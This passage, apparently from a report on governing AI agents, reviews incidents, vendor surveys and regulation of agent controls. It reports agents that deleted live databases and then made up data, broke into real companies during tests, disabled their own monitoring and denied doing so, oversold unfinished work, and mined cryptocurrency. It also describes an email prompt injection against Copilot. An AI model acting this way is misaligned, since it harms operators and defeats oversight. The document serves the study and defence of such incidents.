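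Coding agents can misuse permitted access in more ordinary ways. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It leaked live passwords. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. An agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, whereas a person would probably remember a warning from the first session. The simplest control is to keep live passwords off machines where agents work.

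An agent can contribute to an incident just by giving bad advice. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, recounts a widely reported incident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent for technical help on a company forum. An employee followed the agent's advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A gateway on the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to block, because the agent only wrote a reply. Limits on what the employee could change, or a better answer from the model, might have prevented the incident.

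### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers test their models' hacking ability on practice targets, and in the summer of 2026 several of these tests reached real systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion into part of its live systems in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

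The agents came from an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) states that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a suitable control but wasn't applying it, at least not effectively, where its models were attempting their most dangerous work. OpenAI has reason to judge its own guardrails generously, since the incident prompted a lawsuit against the company.

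OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the intrusions at the time.

It isn't obvious that the model made a mistake in these cases. Anthropic explains that its prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The model came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic argues that the model wouldn't have known a target was real from its realistic appearance, because good practice targets look realistic too.

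That is a fair point, though it favors the model's developer. A model that can break into a company may also be able to find out whose company it is. But if the test machines had been unable to reach the internet, nobody would have to decide how much the model should have noticed.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident, but it hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. They may never find out, since the agent's explanation would have the same weakness as the one Crane received.

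### Faults, detection and repairs

| Case | What the model did | Missing or weak control | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a freeze, then made up data | Separation of test and live databases | The user noticed | Automatic separation |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment | A narrow role and a second reviewer | Amazon hasn't said | Peer review for access to live systems |
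| ROME, published December 2025 | Opened a tunnel and mined cryptocurrency | A block on outgoing traffic | Firewall alerts, matched with training logs | Safety examples for further training |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Took a token it had found and deleted a volume on a guess | A narrow token and delayed deletion | The founder raised the alarm within ten minutes | 48-hour delay on API deletions |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into another company during a test | Confinement of the test network | The victim's own monitoring | Planned changes to networks, monitoring and training |
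| Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Invented a witness statement | None that would have left the task intact | Anthropic found it after 72 days | Police demanded stronger safeguards |

The repairs depended more on what each organization controlled than on what caused the incident. Railway can't retrain Claude, so it changed its API. ROME's researchers were already training a model, so they wrote new training data. OpenAI ran both the model and the network in the Hugging Face case, and its plan covers both. It includes network restrictions, confined execution, automated security tests and monitoring of the models' written reasoning, along with changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment audits. Most of the companies in the table could only make repairs outside the model, so the number of outside repairs is poor evidence that outside controls are the better remedy.

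### How "user error" and "model error" can both be true

Amazon described the Kiro interruption as "user error, not AI error". User error may well have been a cause, but that doesn't rule out AI error, because an accident can have several necessary causes.

The deletion at PocketOS happened because a model deleted a volume on a guess, its token allowed the deletion, and the API carried out the request at once. Changing any one of these would have prevented it. Crane can therefore correctly blame Railway and Cursor, and Railway can correctly point to a token with far more access than the job needed, but neither explanation rules out the other causes.

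Amazon's stronger argument is that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool. This holds for the permission, but less well for the decision to use it. A script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step, and an engineer would have to choose to do it by hand. An agent can itself decide to delete one while working on another task. A role that was too broad may therefore have done no harm for years, until an agent began to use it.

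"User" is also a vague word here. At Amazon, it could mean the engineer who gave Kiro the task or whoever had set up the role. At PocketOS, Crane created the token, but on a page Railway had designed. Calling these incidents user error blames whoever was most directly involved and makes it less likely that anyone will change Railway's page.

How widely each fix applies matters more than blame for preventing the next accident. A token with narrow permissions would protect PocketOS from every model, and from a thief who copied the token. A model that asks before deleting anything would protect every company that uses it, including those with an unrestricted token in a forgotten file. The narrow token is more dependable, but only where somebody has set it up correctly.

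### What the cases leave out

Published incidents are a small and uneven sample. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), from the AI model evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous.

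Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. This is more likely because Anthropic publishes more detail than because its models behave far worse. Gray Swan's tests, which put every model through the same scenarios, produced a very different ranking from the case counts. If readers treat disclosure as evidence of a bad model, companies will disclose less.

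METR found that none of the agents had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is encouraging for outside controls, but METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The finding may also be becoming outdated. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them later denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

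Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI agents and bots between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, on a website that also sells a product called Agent Guardian. Both counts would rise if people used or discussed agents more, even if the agents were getting safer.

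Few sources report how many runs had no incident, which is needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic's review found three intrusions in about 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the researchers' own company. The agent seriously weakened some form of monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and seriously oversold its work in 1.8%, for example by declaring an unfinished task done.

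The 1.9% rate is nearly 900 times Anthropic's, but the two studies counted different things in different settings, so the gap doesn't mean either is wrong. Agents apparently switch off inconvenient checks far more often than they break into companies. A company's rate of agent "incidents" can therefore vary widely depending on what it counts.

The incident reports also don't provide a fair comparison of agents with people and ordinary software. Two months before the Kiro interruption, AWS had a far larger failure, a 15-hour outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, and no AI agent was involved. To find out whether agents are riskier, a company would have to compare the damage per thousand changes made by agents, scripts and employees on systems of similar importance. None of the companies in these cases has published such figures.

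Dramatic stories also spread before anyone has confirmed them. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cover a Swedish reality show that lost its finished season, and both use the word "reportedly". TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* uses "allegedly" for a similar accident on a developer's computer. These stories may be accurate, but the first reports about PocketOS wrongly described the loss as permanent, and a second account from Railway corrected them.

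Incident reports also give a biased picture of controls, in both directions. One bias makes controls outside the model look worse than they are, because the reports mostly leave out cases where those controls worked. When an access token with narrow permissions blocks an agent's action, the agent receives an error message and nobody writes a post about it.

However, the failures that people notice fastest are the ones that outside controls handle best. Crane noticed his missing database within ten minutes. Nobody noticed the false police tip for 72 days, and the three companies that Claude broke into never noticed. A customer service agent that politely refused refunds to customers who deserved them, while staying within its permissions, might never appear in any incident database. People seldom report the harm that narrow tokens and delayed deletion can't prevent, so a list full of deletions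 makes these controls look like a nearly complete answer.

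## What practitioner surveys show

Most companies that run agents never publish how they control them, so surveys are the main source of information on everyday practice. Vendors paid for nearly all the recent surveys, and the results are better evidence of what companies believe about their controls than of how well the controls work.

### A wide gap and a partly circular definition

The survey most directly relevant to platform teams comes from Perforce, which sells tools for managing code and infrastructure. Perforce hired the research firm Panterra to question 820 people in November and December 2025. Perforce (2026) announced the general State of DevOps findings in February. A platform engineering edition based on the same survey, the *State of DevOps Report* (2026), followed in July under the name of Puppet, a company Perforce owns.

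In Perforce's *The State of DevOps Report 2026* (2026), more than half of the respondents held top executive posts, and another 26% were vice-presidents, heads or directors. All of them bought technology for their companies or influenced the purchase, and they had to say they could explain "Agentic AI" to a colleague. So at most a fifth of the sample were the kind of engineers who would know whether a particular rule is switched on.

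In the platform edition, 79% of organisations with mature platforms report mature governance, compared with 14% of those with immature platforms. Puppet's summary calls this "mature governance", while Perforce's July press release calls it "governance automation maturity". A company with careful manual approvals might count as mature under the first description but not the second.

The bigger problem is how Perforce sorted the companies. Its general report defines a high-maturity organisation as one with standardised delivery, highly effective incident response with automated rollback, and automation of at least 61% of deployments. It describes mid-maturity organisations as lacking "the full automation and governance" of the top group. If Perforce counted governance when sorting companies, its definition partly explains why the top group has more of it.

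Those definitions are for DevOps maturity, and Puppet's description of its method for the platform edition doesn't define platform maturity. In that edition's introduction, Puppet lists "embedded governance" and "enforceable guardrails" among the conditions that successful companies build, then attributes their success to platform maturity, so those conditions may be part of what it means by the term. If Perforce scored platforms on them, the comparison between 79% and 14% comes close to measuring the same thing twice.

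Some of the gap would probably remain under a better definition, because a company can't easily enforce a rule in its delivery pipeline if every team has a different pipeline. But the same person rated both the platform and the governance, and an executive who overrates one may well overrate the other. Futurum's *1H 2026 Software Lifecycle Engineering Decision Maker Survey Report* (2026), based on 828 decision-makers, describes a mismatch between companies' views of their own DevOps maturity and how often they release software. To avoid both problems, researchers could sort companies by their release records and then measure the share of their agents' calls that an enforced rule covers.

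Perforce also asked what respondents credited for their success with AI. Among organisations with mature platforms, 73% called platform maturity a critical or significant factor, compared with 44% of less mature ones. These answers are opinions about cause, and companies that have spent heavily on their platforms have reason to credit them. InfoQ's *Platform Engineering Maturity Emerges as a Key Differentiator for Enterprise AI Success* (2026) similarly warns that the figures come from a vendor-sponsored survey and show only a correlation.

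### Who governs

Perforce's survey is also the only one of these with figures on who is responsible for governing AI. According to Puppet, platform or DevOps teams are responsible in 7% of immature organisations and leadership in 21%. In another 47%, responsibility "fragments across teams", which could mean that several teams share it or that a different team holds it in each company. The three figures add up to 75%, with no explanation of the remaining quarter.

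Puppet writes that the platform share "drops" to 7% in immature organisations, but gives no matching figure for mature ones. No figure therefore supports the chapter's main claim, that mature organisations coordinate shared governance through the platform. The question also covered AI in general, including chatbots and coding assistants as well as agents that change live systems.

A platform team can only govern agents if the company has one, and survey estimates of how common such teams are vary widely. InfoQ reports that in research by CNCF and the analyst firm SlashData, only 28% of organisations had a dedicated platform engineering team, and the most common arrangement was collaboration between several teams. Jellyfish (2025), summarising DORA's 2025 survey, puts the figure at 76%. The samples differ, and perhaps the questions do too. People who must choose one description of how their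 company works may not pick "dedicated team", even if they would say yes when asked whether they have one. CNCF promoted the platform as a company's central governance layer in its July post, but if 28% is closer to the truth, that describes a minority of companies.

Existing platform teams may lack the capacity to govern agents. The fourth *State of Platform Engineering* report surveyed 518 practitioners in 2025, with Broadcom as its only sponsor. *Platform engineering maturity in 2026*, an article on the site that published the report, says that 47.4% of teams had a budget under $1 million and 57% saw a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. The largest group, 45.5%, had a dedicated budget but mainly reacted to problems. The article also says that 94% called AI critical or important to the future of platform engineering, but it gives no result on who governs agents.

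It also says that 29.6% of teams didn't measure their success at all, down from 45% in 2024. The article predicts that this share will fall below 15% by 2026, which assumes that one year's fall will repeat. A team that doesn't measure whether its platform works is unlikely to measure how many bad agent actions its rules miss.

Platform engineers are nonetheless taking on some of the work of overseeing AI tools. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed more than 900 people for *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026). Dynatrace's *How to tackle platform engineering's biggest challenges in 2026* reports that 52% of platform engineers now spend time monitoring AI tools for data security, performance and accuracy. Security teams may still get the blame for failures, however. Aikido (2026), which sells security software, found that 53% of its respondents would blame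 the security team if a vulnerability in AI-written code caused trouble later.

### The controls companies report

*The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), another Dynatrace survey, has the fullest list of controls. In November and December 2025, the research firm Y2 questioned 919 senior leaders who worked on agent projects at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Dynatrace asked how they validated what their agents did and let them choose several answers.

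| Way of validating agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data quality checks | 50% |
| Human review of outputs | 47% |
| Monitoring outputs for drift or anomalies | 41% |
| Security validations | 39% |
| Comprehensive logs and traces | 27% |
| Outside audits or certifications | 26% |
| Tests of scenarios or edge cases | 23% |

Most of these are ways to judge an agent's work after it is finished. The options don't cover rules that stop an action, limits on what an agent can reach, or ways to undo a mistake, unless "security validations" includes them. The low figure for logs is also a concern, because a company without good logs can't reconstruct an incident like the one at PocketOS. However, when Dynatrace asked respondents how they monitored their agent systems, 52% chose logging, metrics and tracing tools, so some companies may keep logs without thinking of them as validation.

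Dynatrace's best-known figure, that a human currently verifies 69% of agents' decisions, has a similar problem. Elsewhere the report gives "more than two-thirds" as the share of respondents whose companies have people validate decisions, which is a different quantity. Neither fits well with the table, in which only 47% of companies use human review. If those companies checked every decision and the others checked none, the average company would have people verify 47% of decisions, not 69%. Respondents may have counted a quick approval as verification but not as review, in which case the 69% could include many approvals given without much attention.

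Dynatrace states a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, the standard figure for a random sample of 919, but nothing in its method suggests that the sample was random. Perforce, which also used an online panel, says that giving a margin of error for such a survey would be "technically impossible and improper". Perforce is right, because the margin covers only chance variation from random sampling, and the larger uncertainty is about who joins such panels and how they understand the questions.

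In Perforce's own survey, 39% of organisations had fully automated audit trails. The July press release gives 52%, apparently for companies with a standardised internal developer platform, though its wording could be read as covering everyone. Puppet describes the same 52% as "fully automated governance capabilities", which sounds like a much stronger result because governance would normally include preventing some actions as well as recording them.

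Two-thirds of Perforce's respondents used AI in infrastructure work, such as setting up servers. Fully autonomous AI was reported by 31% of respondents overall and 44% of those with standardised platforms. This fits the view that good controls let companies delegate more. Those companies are safer only if the controls catch enough problems to offset the risk of giving AI more freedom, and Perforce's figures don't cover harm.

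For code that agents write, the main control is review before release. The publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit would benefit if companies bought a separate reviewer, but it is reasonable to worry that an agent may repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own code.

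In the same survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. New Relic, a competitor of Dynatrace, surveyed 200 US technology leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), and 62% said their teams shipped AI-written code without checking it line by line.

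### What counts as an incident

In several vendor surveys, the share of companies reporting trouble from AI-written code ranges from one in five to nearly nine in ten. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned one of these surveys from Coleman Parkes (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). It surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large US and UK companies that build critical software on complicated code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), written for LeadDev, reports the main result. Qodo, a code review company, had Censuswide survey 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March, and published the answers in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026).

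| Who paid | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qodo | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Undo | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months | 81% |
| New Relic | More incidents once AI-written code went live | 78% |
| Qodo | A complete outage directly caused by AI-written code | About 25% |
| Aikido | A serious incident linked to AI-written code | 20% |

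Within Qodo's survey alone, the share falls from 89% for any related incident to about 25% for a complete outage. Even the lower figure depends on respondents knowing the cause, which is often hard to establish, as the dispute over Kiro showed.

The share of companies with "at least one" incident is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI-written code is. Suppose AI writes a tenth of a company's code and is as reliable as the people who write the rest. If the company has 20 production incidents in six months, the chance that AI-written code caused at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A company that used more AI or had more incidents would almost certainly report one. In Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, 40% of enterprises with more than 10,000 employees had suffered an outage caused by AI-written code, the highest share of any size group. This may be because they have more systems that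 can fail.

New Relic's question is better in this respect because it asks whether incidents increased. But a company that ships twice as much code will probably have more incidents even if each change is as safe as before. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* that many of the same leaders rated AI-written code above human code at review. If both answers are accurate, review is missing the faults that matter in live systems.

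All these surveys are mainly about faulty code, which is only one way for an agent to cause harm. The deletion at PocketOS could count under Undo's wording, since a coding tool carried it out, but it wouldn't count as an outage caused by AI-written code. The false tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't count in any of the surveys.

Another Undo result bears more directly on agents that run systems. Stokel-Walker reports that 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. The question doesn't measure how often this happens, but the result supports showing an approver facts from the system itself as well as the agent's explanation.

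Temporal, whose software keeps track of long-running programs, asked agent users about problems of any kind for its *State of Development 2026* (2026). Qualtrics collected answers from 554 people in the United States, Britain and nearby regions in April and May 2026. In the survey, 41.1% ran into issues with agents at least once a day, and 85.5% trusted or somewhat trusted the outputs. Many people evidently regard frequent problems as a normal part of using agents. The biggest obstacle to using agents more was keeping track of their state, which is the problem Temporal's product solves.

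### A missing baseline

Temporal also reports that 80.8% of its respondents used agents daily, up from 47.3% a year earlier. It recruited only people who already used agents, so neither figure describes the industry. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a broader April poll by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In that poll, 37% of respondents used agents daily at work, up from 14% in the site's 2025 survey. Half of the senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, which is another reason for caution about surveys that mainly question executives.

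Trends are hard to follow even within one survey. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's survey asked until 2025 whether people used AI tools in their development process, but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their role at work. Regular users of the site are also more likely to see the survey.

DORA's research was the best candidate for a common baseline. For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, mostly in June and July 2025, and concluded that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. A good internal platform was one of the things that helped companies benefit from AI. According to Harvey's summary in *DORA 2025* (2025), AI increased the amount of software that teams delivered but often reduced stability. These findings agree with Perforce's general argument and come from a much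 larger sample.

It agrees less well with Undo's survey, in which 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Undo chose companies with old, complicated and critical software, where writing code was probably never the slow part. Both results may be right for the companies they cover.

DORA has limits too. Google runs it and sells both cloud services and AI, and DORA's *Sponsors* lists vendors such as Swarmia, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. RedMonk (2025) notes that the 2025 report replaced the ranking of low, medium, high and elite performers with "archetypes", which makes years harder to compare. It adds that DORA's annual report used to be called the *State of DevOps Report* and that its team once worked at Puppet. Readers can therefore easily mistake Perforce's survey for a continuation of DORA's, although Google acquired DORA in 2018.

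Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA has replaced this year's annual survey and report with qualitative and observational research, so there will be no 2026 edition to compare with. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling participants what to do while they waited for the next survey. Circei runs Waydev, which sells engineering measurements, and he advises readers to discount what vendors say, himself included. He thinks the decision is defensible because developers' answers about AI measure perception and soon go out of date. But he also thinks the industry is losing its last widely trusted benchmark from a source with no platform to sell. He overlooks the fact that Google, which runs DORA, has a cloud business.

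### How far practice lags behind the products

These surveys can't measure the lag between what companies could buy and what they use. Perforce and Dynatrace collected their answers in late 2025. AWS made its policy engine for agents generally available in March 2026, and Microsoft published its governance toolkit the same year, so respondents couldn't have reported using either.

The questions are also too general. The headline results from Perforce, Dynatrace and Temporal don't include how many companies give each agent its own identity, send its calls through a gateway, run it in a sandbox or delay the deletions it requests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveys companies on agent identity and permissions, so a better estimate of those controls would have to start with its surveys.

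The general surveys show that many companies haven't finished older and simpler work. In late 2025, 61% of Perforce's respondents lacked fully automated audit trails. Nearly half of the teams in Dynatrace's platform survey still handled some compliance steps by hand. That survey may not be independent of Dynatrace's survey on agents, since the company gives the same sample size, 919, for both.

Buying a product won't close all of this gap. When Dynatrace asked about technical barriers to putting agents into production, the most common answer, at 45%, was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent should act alone and when it should ask a person. A policy engine can enforce such rules, but skilled staff have to write them, and 44% of respondents named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier.

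### Trust in AI and the choice of model

The published results from these surveys don't show whether companies rely on a model's own good behaviour or compare safety results before choosing a model. This is a serious gap, because such data would be the most direct way to find out whether outside controls are replacing alignment in practice.

Dynatrace's survey comes closest to addressing model alignment. Before moving an agent from pilot to production, 44% of its respondents required "adequate monitoring and controls for model behavior", and 55% required accurate or reliable outputs. A company could meet the first requirement by putting a good monitor around a badly behaved model. A model can also give accurate answers in a pilot and still delete another team's files to finish a job. The 23% who tested scenarios or edge cases might have noticed this, but Dynatrace didn't ask whether the results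 led anyone to pick a different model.

Perforce's survey asked about trust in AI without separating trust in the model from trust in the controls around it. Trust was 94% in organisations with formal governance and 51% in those with ad hoc governance. Puppet takes this to mean that teams trust AI when they can verify and trace what it does, and that trust isn't mainly a model problem.

Perforce's other figures make that explanation doubtful. Across the whole sample, 77% had confidence in AI outputs and 39% had fully automated audit trails, so at least 38% were confident without such a trail. That is about half of the confident respondents. Some of them may have had partial records or good experience with a reliable model. Others may have felt safer just because their company had a policy.

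That last possibility is the one that matters for alignment, and Perforce could test for it by adding two questions to its next survey. One would ask whether the company compared safety test results when it last chose or replaced a model, and the other whether it enforces rules on the agent's actions from outside the model. If companies that enforce such rules were less likely to have compared safety results than similar companies that don't, outside controls would probably be drawing attention away from alignment. If they were more likely to have compared them, careful companies would probably be doing both.

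## How official guidance and AI developers divide the work

A company that wants to do both has to know which jobs are its own and which belong to the model's developer. Governments, industry groups and developers have published answers, most of which are advice. The main binding law, the EU AI Act, won't impose its duties on operators of high-risk systems until December 2027.

### Advice from governments

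In early 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists two consultations linked to the initiative: the request for information that included misaligned models among its security risks, with replies due by 9 March, and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, with replies due by 2 April.

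Neither consultation imposed any duties. NIST isn't a regulator, so even a finished standard would bind a private company only through a law or a contract. A standard could still solve problems that no single operator can, such as getting suppliers to label agents the same way in their logs.

National cyber agencies have gone further. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), it is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. The online shop, for example, might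 let the repair agent read logs for some months before allowing it to delete anything.

The agencies' main recommendation, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, is that companies should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The agencies limit this advice to the period before security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, so TinyFish goes a little too far when it takes the advice to mean designing for recovery instead of correctness. The agencies prioritize containment because nobody can test agents well enough yet, which is also a reason to improve the tests.

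The word "develop" causes some confusion. If the shop connects a bought model to its refund system, the shop has designed, developed and deployed an agent, and the AI company has developed only the model. Advice to "developers" of agents may therefore be meant for the shop.

Singapore's framework avoids this problem by addressing whoever deploys the agent. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and called it the first in the world to guide companies on deploying agents responsibly. Its recommendations include limiting an agent's tools and data and having people approve significant actions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they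 built or bought them. An operator in Singapore therefore can't assume that its supplier will answer for the agent's mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does impose duties, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives hiring tools, credit scoring and border control as examples. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. The shop's repair agent probably wouldn't, even if it could delete every customer record, because the Act classifies systems mostly by their use rather than their access.

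Suppose the shop buys an agent to rank applicants. The company that built the agent is the "provider" and has to manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. The shop is the "deployer" and, under Article 26, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about any serious incident. If the shop built the agent itself from a bought model, it would generally have both sets of duties.

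These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain both the provider's and the deployer's duties, so the delay applies to both.

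Companies that train general-purpose models have separate duties, under a chapter of the Act that began to apply in August 2025. The developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For now, the Act requires more of the companies that train the models behind most agents than of the companies that run those agents, whereas the advice written for agents focuses more on the companies that run them. The duties on model developers concern large-scale dangers, so they wouldn't help a customer if the shop's agent wrongly refused a refund.

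### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) released its list of ten agent risks in December 2025 after working with more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Microsoft says its toolkit covers all ten. The list has no legal force, but vendors have adopted it quickly, partly because they can measure a product against ten defined risks.

OWASP writes for people who build and defend applications, so the last column below is an estimate of who can do most about each risk, based on the controls and tests described earlier.

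| Risk | What can happen | Who can do most |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Text the agent reads changes what it tries to do | Both |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Both |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses access it shouldn't have | Operator |
| Supply chain weaknesses | A tool or library turns out to be malicious | Operator |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs dangerous code | Operator |
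| Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on | Both |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker imitates or alters another agent's messages | Operator |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others | Operator |
| Exploitation of human trust | A person approves a bad action because the agent sounds convincing | Both |
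| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose | Developer, with containment by the operator |

The operator can do most about five of the ten risks, while the model's own behaviour matters a great deal in the other five. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes a 2025 attack in which one crafted email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without anyone clicking anything. Either a model that ignored the hidden instruction or a rule that stopped the data from leaving would have prevented it.

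Giving all ten risks equal weight can also mislead a company about how well protected it is. A product that fully handles the five operator risks covers half the list, but it prevents much less than half of the harm if the company's agents mostly go wrong by misusing permitted tools.

### What AI developers tell their customers

None of the large developers treats training alone as enough. Anthropic has said so most directly, by warning that its safeguards are no guarantee and asking customers to think carefully about tools, data and permissions. OpenAI's coding agent has a sandbox, and Google helped to start Agent Sandbox. Both companies would have had little reason to do this if they trusted training alone.

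Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes two new chapters in the company's internal standard that separate the responsibilities of developers and deployers. On another page, Microsoft explains how it shares responsibility with cloud customers. When customers rent a platform or finished software, Microsoft manages the computing infrastructure, the environments for training models and application hosting. Microsoft also says its internal standard "ensures" qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy "by design".

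Microsoft requires everyone who uses its AI services to follow a code of conduct in good faith, as well as the ordinary product terms. This code may matter more to an operator than government advice does, because a supplier can enforce its contract.

The same few companies increasingly sell both AI models and the platform controls for agents. Anthropic trains Claude and supplies the sandbox, hooks and auto mode of Claude Code. Google develops models, runs a cloud platform and owns Wiz, a cloud security company. Microsoft trains its own models, hosts other companies' models, issues agent identities through Entra and publishes an agent governance toolkit.

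A company that sells both a model and its controls has an advantage, because it can find out which errors the model keeps making and train against them. But its logs mostly contain errors that the controls caught, and training on those adds little protection. The company also chooses whether to fix the model or the controls after a failure. Adding a filter is usually quicker and cheaper than retraining, and the customer may be unable to tell whether it was the better choice.

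### Microsoft's draft code for its models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public consultation. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. The models must not help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that the models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

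According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is the most relevant part for operators, because a gateway works better when the model accepts its refusals. Microsoft would be using training to make outside controls more effective.

Microsoft isn't using the draft in training yet, so no one knows whether it will work. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and to use it for models from 2027. Writing a rule is also much easier than training a model to follow it in situations the writers didn't foresee. Anthropic's model also had written instructions when it sent the false murder tip.

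Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code of conduct covers only Microsoft's own models, not other companies' models that it hosts. A customer who runs another company's model on Microsoft's cloud gets a model shaped by that company's training, regardless of Microsoft's code.

### Models as insiders

Less than a month later, Microsoft's chief executive argued for the other layer. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat every advanced model as they treat a powerful employee. The model need not be malicious to pose a risk, because anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies have decades of practice in managing that risk through identity controls, limited privileges, logs and containment.

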